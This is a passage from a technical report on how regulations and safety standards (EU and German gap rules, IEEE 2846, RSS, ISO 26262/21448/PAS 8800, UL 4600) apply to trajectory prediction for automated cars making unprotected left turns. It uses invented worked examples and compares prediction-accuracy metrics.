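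The regulation requires that the TTC "never falls below" the threshold, but whether a turn passes can depend on when the evaluator measures it. In the left turn described earlier, the oncoming car was 60 metres away at 15 m/s, which gives a TTC of 4.0 seconds, exactly the threshold at that speed. The turning car needed 3.9 seconds to clear the crossing point. If the evaluator checks only when the car starts to move, the turn just passes, although the car would clear with only 0.1 seconds to spare unless the other driver braked. If the threshold must hold until the turning car is clear, the oncoming car has to be 7.9 seconds away at the start, or about 119 metres. The words "never falls below" favour this stricter reading. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) advises manufacturers and authorities on testing but gives no dedicated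 guidance on this set of scenarios.

An earlier EU draft set a flat four-second minimum gap for turning across or crossing traffic. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) objected that this would needlessly restrict routine turns in dense city traffic, where gaps that large are uncommon, and gave the example of an oncoming car travelling at 30 km/h. Germany's regulation on autonomous vehicles (Gesetze im Internet) uses a flat three seconds but lets manufacturers justify other values.

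| Speed of priority car | EU formula | German rule (3 s) | Earlier EU draft (4 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.9 s, 24 m | 25 m | 33 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.8 s, 53 m | 42 m | 56 m |
| 70 km/h | 4.7 s, 92 m | 58 m | 78 m |

The EU formula is more lenient than the draft in slow traffic and stricter above 54 km/h. This makes sense because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Under the German rule, a driver at 70 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react would have to brake at about 6.5 m/s² to stop in time, more than twice the rate used in the EU formula.

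### What the formula leaves to prediction

The gap formula needs only a distance and a speed, but using it does not necessarily avoid reliance on a learned model. The regulation measures TTC to the point where the two vehicles' paths intersect, and the oncoming car has not driven its path yet. A person or software must therefore first decide which cars will cross in front of the automated vehicle.

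Suppose an automated car is about to turn left, and an oncoming car 40 metres away is travelling at 50 km/h and drifting towards its own left-turn lane. If the oncoming car turns left, the formula requires no minimum gap, because at most junctions the paths of two cars turning left from opposite directions don't cross. If it goes straight on, the automated car needs a gap of 53 metres and must wait. If the model wrongly predicts a left turn, the software leaves the oncoming car out of the calculation and can then report that it complied with the rule, which is correct given that prediction.

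Assumptions about speed cause a similar problem. If the planner assumes that oncoming cars obey a 25 mph limit, it will accept a gap of 38 metres. A car doing 40 mph covers that distance in 2.1 seconds, but the gap needed at that speed is about 4.5 seconds, or 80 metres. If its driver reacts and brakes as the regulation assumes, the car will still be doing about 36 mph when it reaches the crossing point. The EU formula uses the priority car's speed, which a system can measure if it can see the car. For merging, the German regulation allows the manufacturer to use the speed limit instead. This simplifies the calculation but gives no protection against speeding drivers.

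The EU formula also doesn't account for a driver who speeds up to catch a green light. Like TTC, it assumes a steady speed, at least until the driver brakes.

### IEEE 2846

The engineering body IEEE addressed such assumptions in its technical standard IEEE 2846, published in April 2022. The working group explained the reasoning in a presentation shortly before publication (IEEE, 2022). Drivers plan for what they know from experience could happen. They do not normally plan for the car ahead to brake as hard as physically possible, or assume that a pedestrian they are passing will leap into the road. The presentation defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

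The standard lists common driving situations and which properties of other road users' movement a developer must make assumptions about in each. In the presentation's sample for an intersection with a clear view, these are the strongest and weakest braking to expect, how quickly a road user might change direction, and how long they take to respond. If something blocks the view, the developer must also assume limits on the acceleration of people or vehicles that may be hidden. The intersection scenarios allow for drivers who break the rules, such as by running a red light, and for drivers who give up their right of way.

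These assumptions are written as symbols, such as β_max for maximum braking, and developers have to supply the values. The working group's review of 30 technical documents shows how much the data vary. Two studies of people on crossings at intersections reported average walking speeds of 1.5 and 1.93 m/s, while the top speed in one study of jaywalkers was 4.6 m/s. The EU regulation requires the vehicle to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h (1.4 m/s), which is slower than both averages. For faster pedestrians, the vehicle may switch to reducing the severity of a collision if it can no longer avoid one and the manufacturer can show that switching improves safety. Germany's figures are 7 km/h for pedestrians and 25 km/h for cyclists, compared with 15 km/h for cyclists in the EU regulation.

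IEEE has amended the standard but not replaced it. According to a status report (IEEE, 2026), the working group published amendment 2846a in May 2026, adding scenarios and types of road user. It initially sold the amendment as an approved draft, with formal publication due that summer. A separate guide, IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, gives developers a method for applying the standard. Developers identify the relevant scenario and road users, decide which assumptions apply, update them as the situation develops, and then justify the values they chose.

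*WG*, the IEEE working group's web page, states that IEEE 2846 does not cover prediction and perception errors and does not guarantee safety. A developer can therefore follow the standard and still have a poor prediction model. The 2022 presentation makes a stronger claim, that IEEE 2846 is the only standard of its kind to provide "a framework for acceptable risk". But the risk a developer accepts depends on numbers that the standard leaves the developer to choose.

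The group's eight voting members in May 2026 were all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, while regulators attended occasionally as observers. These companies know a lot about how people drive, but they benefit if the accepted assumptions let their vehicles move more freely. An approval authority should therefore ask where each number in those assumptions came from, even if the developer followed the standard.

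### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and reachability analysis

In 2017 Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The formulas define safe distances for different situations, using assumed limits on response time, acceleration and braking. When a car no longer has a safe distance, it must make a "proper response", usually braking. If every road user did so, and the assumed limits held, there would be no collisions. The name comes from the idea that someone who breaks the rules is responsible for the resulting crash.

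At a junction, a car without priority is safe under RSS if it can still stop before the area where the paths cross, or if the two cars cannot be in that area at the same time, whatever they do within the assumed limits. Suppose a turning car creeps forward at 3 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². RSS assumes the car may accelerate during its response time. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second before braking, it travels 3.75 metres in total before stopping. While it is at least that far from the oncoming lane, it can still stop in time, so a bad forecast only delays it. Any closer, its safety depends on what the oncoming car can do.

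RSS makes the same allowance for acceleration by the other driver. In the EU example, a driver at 50 km/h who accelerates at 2 m/s² for 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 3 m/s² needs 71 metres to stop. The EU formula, which leaves out the acceleration, gives 53 metres. RSS also requires a driver with priority to avoid a crash where possible, even when someone else wrongly pulls out.

For each future time t, reachability analysis computes the set R(t) of all positions that another road user could occupy, given any starting state consistent with the sensor readings and any combination of steering, braking and acceleration within specified physical limits. If the automated car's planned path avoids R(t) at every moment, no behaviour by that road user within those limits can cause a collision.

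In the earlier left turn, suppose the oncoming car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 6 m/s². After three seconds, it could be anywhere between 19 and 54 metres further on. It could reach the crossing point, 60 metres away, in 3.3 seconds. The turning car needs 3.9 seconds to get clear, so the turn fails the analysis. If the developer instead assumes that the oncoming car will not exceed its current 15 m/s, it arrives after 4.0 seconds at the earliest, and the turn just passes.

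Within five seconds, the set grows to about 81 metres long and spreads into every road the oncoming car could enter. Developers often shrink it by assuming, for example, that drivers stay on their own side of the road or roughly obey the speed limit. This makes the method practical, but the guarantee then covers only drivers who behave that way.

Sometimes no plan is safe against everything another driver might do. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) analysed a left turn at 4.5 m/s with the oncoming traffic hidden from view. It found that the automated vehicle could not be safe in the worst case, even if it tried to avoid the collision once the oncoming car came into view. The analysis assumes that the vehicle may not enter the junction just to get a better view, because the law in most places forbids it. If a car cannot see more by creeping up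 to the edge of the oncoming lane, it must accept some risk or take another route.

### Checking a learned model against the rules

Evaluators can check the model's forecasts against the reachable set. If the model predicts that an oncoming car will travel 70 metres in three seconds, when it could cover at most 54, the forecast is physically impossible. Software can easily catch such errors, but they are rarely the dangerous ones. A forecast that the oncoming driver will brake passes the check even if the driver has no intention of braking, because braking is physically possible. Reachability analysis also cannot show whether a forecast given an 80% probability should have been given 30%.

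Checking the decisions that depended on a forecast is more useful than averaging accuracy over all forecasts, because most forecasts concern vehicles that would not affect the car's decision. An evaluator can search recorded left turns for those where the car's path avoided every predicted path but not every position other vehicles could have reached. In these turns, the car went because the model predicted that no vehicle would enter its path, even though one could have. The evaluator can then check how often that prediction was correct.

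A system can also run such a check while driving. The IEEE presentation gives the example of a trajectory monitor, separate from the planner, that confirms each planned path accounts for the required assumptions. At a left turn, the monitor could apply the gap formula to every oncoming car that could lawfully go straight, whatever the model predicts. This would prevent the mistake in the example of the car drifting towards its left-turn lane. The monitor still depends on perception to detect the other road user.

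The monitor loses much of its value if it uses the prediction model to decide which road users to check. This could easily happen, because the method in IEEE 3321 begins by identifying "safety-relevant agents", and a forecast is an obvious way to do that. Selecting them using the map and the traffic rules is safer, but the monitor must then check many cars that will never cross the vehicle's path.

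The assumptions can also guide testing. An annex to IEEE 2846 uses them to limit the combinations of speed, braking and direction given to a simulated road user, so that tests cover all foreseeable behaviour but nothing impossible. To test a prediction model, an evaluator could take one recorded approach to a junction and vary the oncoming driver's braking from none to the assumed maximum. The model's predicted probability that the car will stop should rise as the braking gets stronger. If the probability is already high under very light braking, the model is relying on something else, perhaps the indicator or the habits of drivers at that junction.

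Work from 2026 tends to apply such rules to the whole vehicle. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* proposes several measures for unprotected left turns, including violations of the safe gap to oncoming traffic, breaches of traffic law and slow reactions to hazards. An evaluator can take these black-box measures without access to the software, so they suit an authority that has only the car. They work equally well for a single network with no separate prediction model. However, a safe gap does not show that the forecast was right, because the car may have waited for another reason or the oncoming driver may have braked to make room.

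Conformal prediction sets its safety margin from a model's past errors instead of from fixed limits on behaviour.

### Caution and busy junctions

A car that plans for everything other drivers might do may never find a gap. If 1,200 oncoming cars an hour arrive at random, a standard traffic engineering formula gives an average wait of 4.4 seconds for a 4.0-second gap and 31 seconds for a 7.9-second gap. These gaps correspond to the two readings of the EU rule in the example above, so the choice of when to measure TTC could decide whether a robotaxi is usable at that junction. Real traffic often arrives in groups released by signals further back, which leaves longer gaps between groups.

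Overcaution does not guarantee safety, and long waits can also cause danger, for instance if the driver behind loses patience and overtakes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reports tests of Autoware.Universe in which most runs without a collision ended with the automated car letting the other vehicle go first. In over 90% of them, the two vehicles passed the crossing point between 4.2 and 11.4 seconds apart. The system's seven collisions all happened in runs that began with only 1.4 to 4.3 metres to spare. It braked from the start of each of these runs, at an average of no more than 2.7 m/s². Waiting longer for a gap would not have helped, because the vehicles were already in danger when the runs began.

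Better planning can recover some of the lost time. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) tested a planner that prepares for the other car either braking or not braking. In one simulated scenario, the automated car had priority, but an oncoming car might turn left in front of it. Three seconds into the run, it was still unclear what the other driver would do, but the plan covered both possibilities. The automated car got through first more often without causing additional collisions. Such a planner can keep the car moving while it waits for more information, but the car needs enough room to stop if the other driver does not yield. The small probing movements described earlier work in a similar way.

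Developers can also loosen the assumptions. If a company records thousands of drivers at a junction and finds that hardly any accelerate towards a turning car, it could use a lower acceleration limit and accept smaller gaps. This is reasonable in principle, since even the EU's figures of 1.5 seconds and 3 m/s² are assumptions about how people drive. But the recordings may not include the drivers who matter most, such as someone speeding late at night. People may also drive differently once they learn that robotaxis always give way. If the company uses the same recordings to train the prediction model and to set the limits that check it, both may be wrong about the same rare driver.

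Much of the apparent conflict between caution and progress disappears if the forecast can only make the autonomous car more careful. The model could make the car wait when the formula would let it go, for example because an oncoming driver seems to be speeding up, but could not make it go when the formula requires it to wait. Ignoring a forecast that someone will yield usually causes only a short delay, because a driver who is giving way slows down and the required gap shrinks with that driver's speed. At 18 km/h, the EU formula requires only 2.3 seconds, or 12 metres, so the autonomous car can go within a few seconds without relying on a guess about the driver's intentions.

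This does not help where traffic is heavy and nobody slows down. Human drivers often make such turns by edging out until someone lets them in, which relies on another driver braking. An automated car could do the same only if its developer had good evidence about how often other drivers fail to brake. Without that evidence, the developer can reroute the car, for example by replacing the left turn with three right turns, or exclude the junction from the ODD.

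## Engineering standards for learned driving components

Approval rules leave most questions about a prediction model to the manufacturer, so the evidence an authority receives depends heavily on the engineering standards the company followed. Five standards are especially relevant, four from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and one from UL, an American safety-standards organisation. ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but perform badly, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components. ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 cover the whole ADS and its safety case. None of the five sets a maximum error rate for a prediction model.

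### ISO 26262 and faults

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which is protection against hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. Turning left in front of an oncoming car rates badly on all three, because the crash can kill, left turns come up on most city drives, and a driverless car has nobody to brake if the software does not. The hazard would normally get ASIL D, the strictest of four integrity levels. The level determines how rigorously the company must design, review and test the parts involved.

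For a prediction model, ISO 26262 covers problems such as a memory fault that corrupts the parameters, or the map-coordinate mistake that Chao and colleagues described. The standard also requires independent safety mechanisms that catch a sufficient share of faults, as *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) explains in a proposal for monitoring AI components.

The software methods in ISO 26262 suit learned models less well than hand-written code. Engineers often measure how much of the code their tests have run, because an untested branch may contain an error. But a neural network runs nearly the same code for every input, so a test with one oncoming car can run almost all of it and reveal very little about how the model handles other cars.

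A company can also give a prediction model no integrity level, for instance by assigning the strict requirements to a separate checking layer. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that such a component can still cause hazards by performing poorly. If the checking layer relies on the model's forecasts, the model affects safety regardless of its rating.

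### ISO 21448 and poor performance

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers forecasts that are wrong even though nothing has broken. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which can lie in the specification or in performance. For example, the specification is insufficient if it omits the fact that drivers sometimes leave an indicator on by mistake. If it includes this but the model still relies too heavily on indicators, the model's performance is insufficient. In both cases, the triggering condition is an oncoming car that signals a turn but goes straight on.

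*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains how ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. An oncoming car that signals, slows and turns is a known scenario and normally harmless. A car that signals and goes straight on is known and hazardous, so the developer might require the automated car to wait until the other car has slowed. An unknown hazardous scenario might be local drivers using a junction's turning lane to overtake a queue, which the developer learns about only after a test car nearly pulls out in front of one of them. Developers search for such cases in recordings, simulations and road tests. Each case they find becomes a known scenario that they can work on, but they cannot count how many remain undiscovered.

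Retraining a model to fix its behaviour at one junction can change its behaviour at another, making harmless scenarios hazardous. The developer therefore has to recheck the scenarios previously found harmless as well as those found hazardous.

Patel and colleagues reviewed 51 papers from 2018 to 2023, selected from 1,014 search results. The papers on machine learning dealt mostly with perception, such as detecting objects in fog, and the review covers trajectory prediction only briefly. Several of the proposed methods had little real-world testing or had been tried on only one function, such as emergency braking. Patel and colleagues also found no unified criteria for judging whether a SOTIF measure works, so two evaluators can use different methods on the same system and reach different conclusions. These findings cover research papers, and companies may have better unpublished methods.

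### ISO/PAS 8800 and AI components

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both earlier standards to AI components in production vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods in detail, such as the deep neural networks that most prediction models use.

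A developer has to decide which standard applies to which part of a system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) did this for a system that estimates how much charge remains in a battery, placing the AI model under ISO/PAS 8800 and the conventional parts under ISO 26262. The study left out ISO 21448 because the system needed no complex sensors. A motion prediction model depends on cameras, lidar and radar, so its developer needs all three standards.

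The team responsible for the whole vehicle retains the hazard analysis and gives the AI developers safety requirements, which they turn into requirements for the model and its data. The AI developers then test the model, build an argument that it meets its requirements, and plan how to check it in service. They must also tell the vehicle team about any conditions in which the model does not meet its requirements, so that the vehicle team can add a safeguard or narrow the ODD.

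*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, illustrates the method with a model that detects stop signs. The vehicle team starts with a limit on the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. It uses this limit and the car's braking distance to derive a requirement that the model detect stop signs in 95% of camera frames when the signs are within 80 metres. The AI developers translate this and two other requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on mean average precision, a standard measure that combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors. The model must meet that minimum across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction.

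If the 95% figure is an average over all frames, a detector could meet it while never detecting one sign in 20, and the vehicle would drive through those signs. A detector that misses one frame in 20 of every sign would get the same score, but the vehicle would stop at every sign.

The data requirements are also harder to meet than they look. Hawkins asks for samples of every viable combination of conditions, and the listed levels give 1,728 combinations. The example has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, about 1,200 per kind. Some combinations cannot occur, but the developers would still have no image for many of the rest. Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic rain, fog and glare. People outside the development team assemble the final test data and add difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at low light. The chosen model keeps its score up to a haze level of 0.5.

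### A worked example for an oncoming car

The same method can apply to prediction. The example below uses invented numbers and does not come from ISO/PAS 8800 or any company's safety case. An automated car is waiting to make an unprotected left turn. A model predicts whether each oncoming car will go straight or also turn left, which would keep it out of the automated car's path.

The hazard is that the automated car turns left in front of an oncoming car because the model wrongly predicted that the oncoming car would turn. The vehicle team sets a limit of one collision from this error per ten million left turns.

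**Safety requirement.** The planner disregards an oncoming car only if the model gives it less than a 0.1% chance of going straight. A miss is a car that gets such a low figure and then goes straight. The team assumes that:

- each left turn involves one oncoming car that goes straight and is close enough to hit;
- the automated car pulls out after every miss;
- one of the two cars brakes in time in nine cases out of ten.

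The collision rate per turn is then a tenth of the miss rate, so the model may miss no more than one such car in a million. A model that always predicted "straight" would meet this requirement but would never recognise a turning car. A second requirement therefore sets a minimum share of turning cars that the model must recognise before they reach the junction.

The training recordings must come from the car's own sensors and cover every junction layout and lighting condition in the operational design domain (ODD). They must also include at least 2,000 oncoming cars that slowed, signalled or drifted towards the turning lane and then went straight on. Such cars are rare in ordinary traffic, and without enough examples the model could learn that slowing always means turning. Each example is labelled with what the car did next, unless the sensors lost sight of it. Staff review those cases by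 hand, because discarding them would remove some of the hardest ones.

A separate team tests the model on ordinary traffic at junctions that the developers did not use for training. Each oncoming car counts once, however many predictions the model makes about it. If the model has no misses in *n* independent encounters, the team can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million encounters without a miss. A test fleet of 50 cars, each with 20 such encounters a day, would need more than eight years.

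The team adds a runtime check on the speed of oncoming cars. Few drivers take a city left turn at more than 30 km/h, so the planner may ignore an oncoming car only once its measured speed is below that. This stops most wrong predictions from causing harm, so the requirement on the model can be looser, by an amount that depends on how many wrong predictions still get past the check.

| Misses that get past the speed check | Permitted miss rate | Encounters needed without a miss |
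|---|---|---|
| All (no check) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

With the last row, the fleet could finish in a month. But the one-in-100 figure is doubtful, because both the model and the speed check could fail when a driver slows down, hesitates and then goes straight. The main test cannot settle this, because a model that passes has no misses on which to test the speed check. The team would have to use the deliberately difficult recordings and argue that the misses in them resemble those that would happen in traffic.

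Another runtime measure estimates how well the prediction model is performing. Shao, Li and Wang (2023) trained an additional module to do this in *Self-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Safe Autonomous Driving*, so that the vehicle could respond when predictions became unreliable. This could catch problems that a speed limit would not, although a module trained on the same recordings as the prediction model may be overconfident about the same rare drivers. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) found that existing methods for assuring machine learning focus on development and give less attention to monitoring during operation. The BSI example also ends before the car goes into service.

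The company can now claim that, within this operational design domain, wrongly predicting that an oncoming car will turn causes no more than one collision in ten million left turns. The test supports the miss rate, the difficult recordings support the speed check, and traffic data must support the assumption that someone brakes in time in nine cases out of ten. If the true figure is eight in ten, the expected number of collisions doubles even with the same model. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore requires the company to keep re-evaluating the argument while the vehicles are in service, when it can count misses that did not end in a collision.

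### ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600

The claim above covers one kind of error in one kind of manoeuvre, and a safety case for a robotaxi has to combine many such claims. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on combining such claims for Level 3 systems, which can ask a human to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human within their ODD. It describes a layered safety case, from the level of risk the company accepts down to evidence about individual parts. One of its examples validates a system by calculating collision rates, and an annex applies the ideas in ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. The document exempts any ADS already in use or under development when it was published in April 2025, including most robotaxis now on the road.

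UL 4600 also concerns the safety case. "We're not standardizing the product," Phil Koopman, its lead technical contributor, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Companies may use any sensors and software, but their safety case must address a long list of topics, which according to GlobalSpec include the effects of biased training data and inaccurate simulation models. UL Standards & Engagement expects the safety case for a fleet to address thousands of questions about how prediction, braking and other functions respond to events, with test, simulation or field evidence for each response.

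UL 4600's list can help a team notice something it forgot, such as how the model behaves when a lorry hides part of an oncoming car, but it cannot show that the team's answer is right. The scope published by UL Standards & Engagement describes the standard's requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

The assessment process has a similar limit. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether each claim links to its evidence, while experts within the development team assess the technical substance. The assessment report states how far the company conformed to UL 4600 but does not disclose the safety case. In the worked example, the auditor would confirm that the speed check has a figure and a source, and the company's own experts would judge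 whether the figure of one in 100 is believable.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) uses the two documents together and argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient on their own for Levels 3 to 5. This is reasonable, since neither gives a company a complete argument for running a car with nobody in charge. But a larger framework does not supply better evidence about a forecast, so the figures in the worked example would be just as uncertain in a UL 4600 safety case.

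### Legal status and revisions

All five standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Regulators mostly use them to describe good practice. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and in the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448. In a 2020 notice about possible American rules, NHTSA discussed ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 without requiring any of them. The newer documents have less legal standing, and the Estonian catalogue entry for ISO's TS 5083 does not link it to any directive or regulation. A law may require a safety case without specifying which of these standards the manufacturer should use to build it.

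ISO is revising all four of its documents:

- **ISO 26262.** The 2018 edition remains current. A draft of the vocabulary for the next edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, was still at the working stage in March 2026. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body, dates the start of work on the software part to October 2024.
- **ISO 21448.** The 2022 edition remains current. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.
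- **ISO/PAS 8800.** ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and has since registered two parts of a full international standard. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements, leaving the details of machine learning to later parts.
- **ISO/TS 5083.** ISO marked it for revision in December 2025, seven months after publication.

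The third and most recent edition of UL 4600, from March 2023, added coverage of autonomous lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

With so many revisions under way, a company's statement that it follows "ISO 8800" or "SOTIF" is hard to interpret unless it names the edition. A robotaxi that takes four years to develop could reach the road after the standards behind its safety case have changed.

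### Driving models without a separate predictor

The worked example depends on engineers being able to test the prediction model on its own, but some newer systems have no separate prediction model. For example, a vision-language-action model takes in camera images and written instructions, and produces driving actions along with comments on what it is doing.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built part of a safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model. They started with a hazard analysis of five functions: processing camera images, reaching the destination, commenting on the scene, aligning actions and rejecting dangerous instructions. They examined how these could fail in nine situations, including at an intersection. They then wrote two reusable argument templates, one for showing that the system rejects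 dangerous instructions and one for showing that it accepts safe ones.

None of the five functions covers predicting what other road users will do. The templates would help when a passenger tells the car to turn into traffic, but a car can also misjudge an oncoming driver without a bad instruction. SimLingo runs only in a simulator, and the safety case states as background that the simulated vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Real drivers respond to the automated car, so random traffic provides little evidence of whether SimLingo can anticipate those responses. Yu and colleagues present the work as a first step and plan to add arguments about uncertainty and interactive traffic. They also cite an earlier safety case for the learned trajectory predictor in Baidu's Apollo, which engineers could examine as a separate component.

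Much of the worked example would still apply to a single network. Testers could play it sensor recordings of left turns and count how often it decides to go in front of a car that then continues straight. The permitted rate could stay at one in 10,000, and the speed check could block the chosen path instead of overruling a forecast. However, testers would need full sensor recordings, not just tracks of other cars. They also could not tell from a failure whether the network overlooked the oncoming car or misjudged what it would do, and a pass would not show that the network had judged this correctly.

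Systems that include a general language model raise further problems. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) found that the methods in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for language models, and that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model pursues what people intend. Responsibility is also divided, because the carmaker can only work around some problems that the company training the model can fix. Slow responses are a more ordinary risk. At 50 km/h an oncoming car covers 14 metres during a one-second delay, about a quarter of the 53-metre gap that EU rules require at that speed.

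### Should the standards set thresholds?

Critics often say that these standards prescribe a process but not a result. A company can define its requirements, document its data, test its model and write a well-organised safety argument, yet still have an error rate that is too high. UL confirms that UL 4600 sets no pass or fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. The introduction to ISO's August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 explains that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk were not possible because AI has so many uses in vehicles and the technology changes quickly.

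The worked example supports that explanation for individual components. The same prediction model could be allowed to miss one car in 10,000 if the speed check worked well, but only one in a million without it. A different speed limit or a junction with a poor view would also change the figure. A single threshold would rule out some safe vehicles if it were set for the worst case, and let some dangerous ones through if it were set for the average vehicle. IEEE 2846 leaves its assumptions about other drivers to the developer for much the same reason.

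For random hardware failures, ISO 26262 sets a numerical target of less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours at the strictest level. This target is workable because engineers can use long records of similar chips to estimate how often a type of chip fails. But prediction errors depend on the traffic as well as the product, and retraining can suddenly change the error rate.

The argument is much weaker for the vehicle as a whole. Collisions per million left turns can be compared across vehicles whatever software they run, and regulators already set some limits of this kind, such as the speeds at which an ADS must avoid a crossing pedestrian. A standard could set a maximum collision rate for a manoeuvre and leave each company to work out what its prediction model must achieve. Proving such a low rate before release would be difficult.

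Even without setting a threshold, standards bodies could also require a company to show how its limit for the model follows from the vehicle's target, and how the limit changes if each assumption is wrong. An outside assessor could then see that the worked example depends mostly on the speed check and ask for better evidence about it. Shared measures would help too, since Patel and colleagues found that evaluators lack common criteria. The German standards body DIN reports in *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* that ISO began two relevant projects in June 2026. Both will produce technical reports, which are ISO documents that give information but contain no requirements.

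## How prediction accuracy is measured and what the scores miss

The worked example in the previous section depended on how often a model wrongly rules out an oncoming car going straight. Researchers rarely report that figure. They usually give a model the first few seconds of a traffic recording and measure how far its predicted paths are from the paths the road users then took. These scores are easy to compute and useful for comparing models, but a model can score well and still produce dangerous forecasts.

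### Distance scores and current results

Average displacement error (ADE) is the average distance between the predicted and actual positions over the whole forecast. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last time step. With predicted position ŷₜ, actual position yₜ and T time steps:

ADE = (1/T) × Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

FDE = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖

When a model returns several paths, usually six, benchmarks tend to score only the one closest to the actual path. minADE is the smallest average displacement error among the predicted paths, and minFDE is the smallest final displacement error. The miss rate is the share of cases in which every predicted path ends too far from the actual endpoint. *HiMAP* (2026), a research predictor, uses a limit of two metres.

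Scoring only the best predicted path avoids penalizing a model for predicting both a left turn and straight travel, since the driver can only do one of them. But the evaluator picks that path after seeing what the driver did, and that information isn't available when the planner has to act.

Three public datasets dominate this research. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains 103,354 driving episodes of 20 seconds each, according to *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026). Argoverse 2 has about 250,000 scenarios from six US cities, each with five seconds of past movement and six seconds to predict. The nuScenes prediction set has about 50,000 scenarios and only two positions per second, according to *SHARP* (2026).

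The table gives leading results for two benchmarks. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) listed the Argoverse 2 results in October 2026, and *Mode-as-Sequence* reported the results for Waymo's interaction benchmark in May.

| Benchmark | Model | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | DeMo | 0.61 m | 1.17 m | 13% |
| Argoverse 2 | DONUT | 0.63 m | 1.16 m | 14% |
| Waymo interaction | Parallel ModeSeq | 0.77 m | 1.69 m | 38% |

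The Waymo benchmark scores pairs of interacting road users together, so its figures are not comparable with those for Argoverse 2. The top entries on both datasets have very similar scores. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) noted in *Closing the Loop* that only 8 cm separated the top 20 entries on Waymo's leaderboard.

Errors are much larger when a model can predict only one path. On Argoverse 2, the lowest single-path final error listed by Xu and colleagues is 3.74 metres, which is about the width of a traffic lane and more than three times the best-of-six figure.

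### Six paths for one oncoming car

In this invented example, an automated car is waiting to turn left. An oncoming car 45 metres away is travelling at 15 m/s and will reach the crossing point in three seconds. The automated car needs 3.9 seconds to get clear, so if it goes now and the other driver carries straight on without braking, they will crash. Model A returns six paths covering the next five seconds:

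| Predicted path of the oncoming car | Probability |
|---|---|
| Turns left at normal speed | 45% |
| Turns left slowly | 25% |
| Stops in its left-turn lane | 15% |
| Turns left, cutting the corner | 8% |
| Slows to let the automated car go | 5% |
| Goes straight on at 15 m/s | 2% |

The oncoming car goes straight on and ends up 0.4 metres from the end of the sixth path, so the minFDE is 0.4 metres, an excellent score. But suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 100 points to a crash and 3 points to waiting for the next gap. The expected penalty for turning is 0.02 × 100 = 2 points, which is less than 3, so the planner turns into the path of the oncoming car. A planner that used only the most likely path would also turn.

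Model B predicts the same six manoeuvres but assigns a 90% probability to the car going straight, so the planner waits. The model's straight path is less accurate, ending 2.5 metres from the car's true position.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| minFDE | 0.4 m | 2.5 m |
| Counts as a miss | No | Yes |
| minFDE plus probability penalty | 1.36 | 2.51 |
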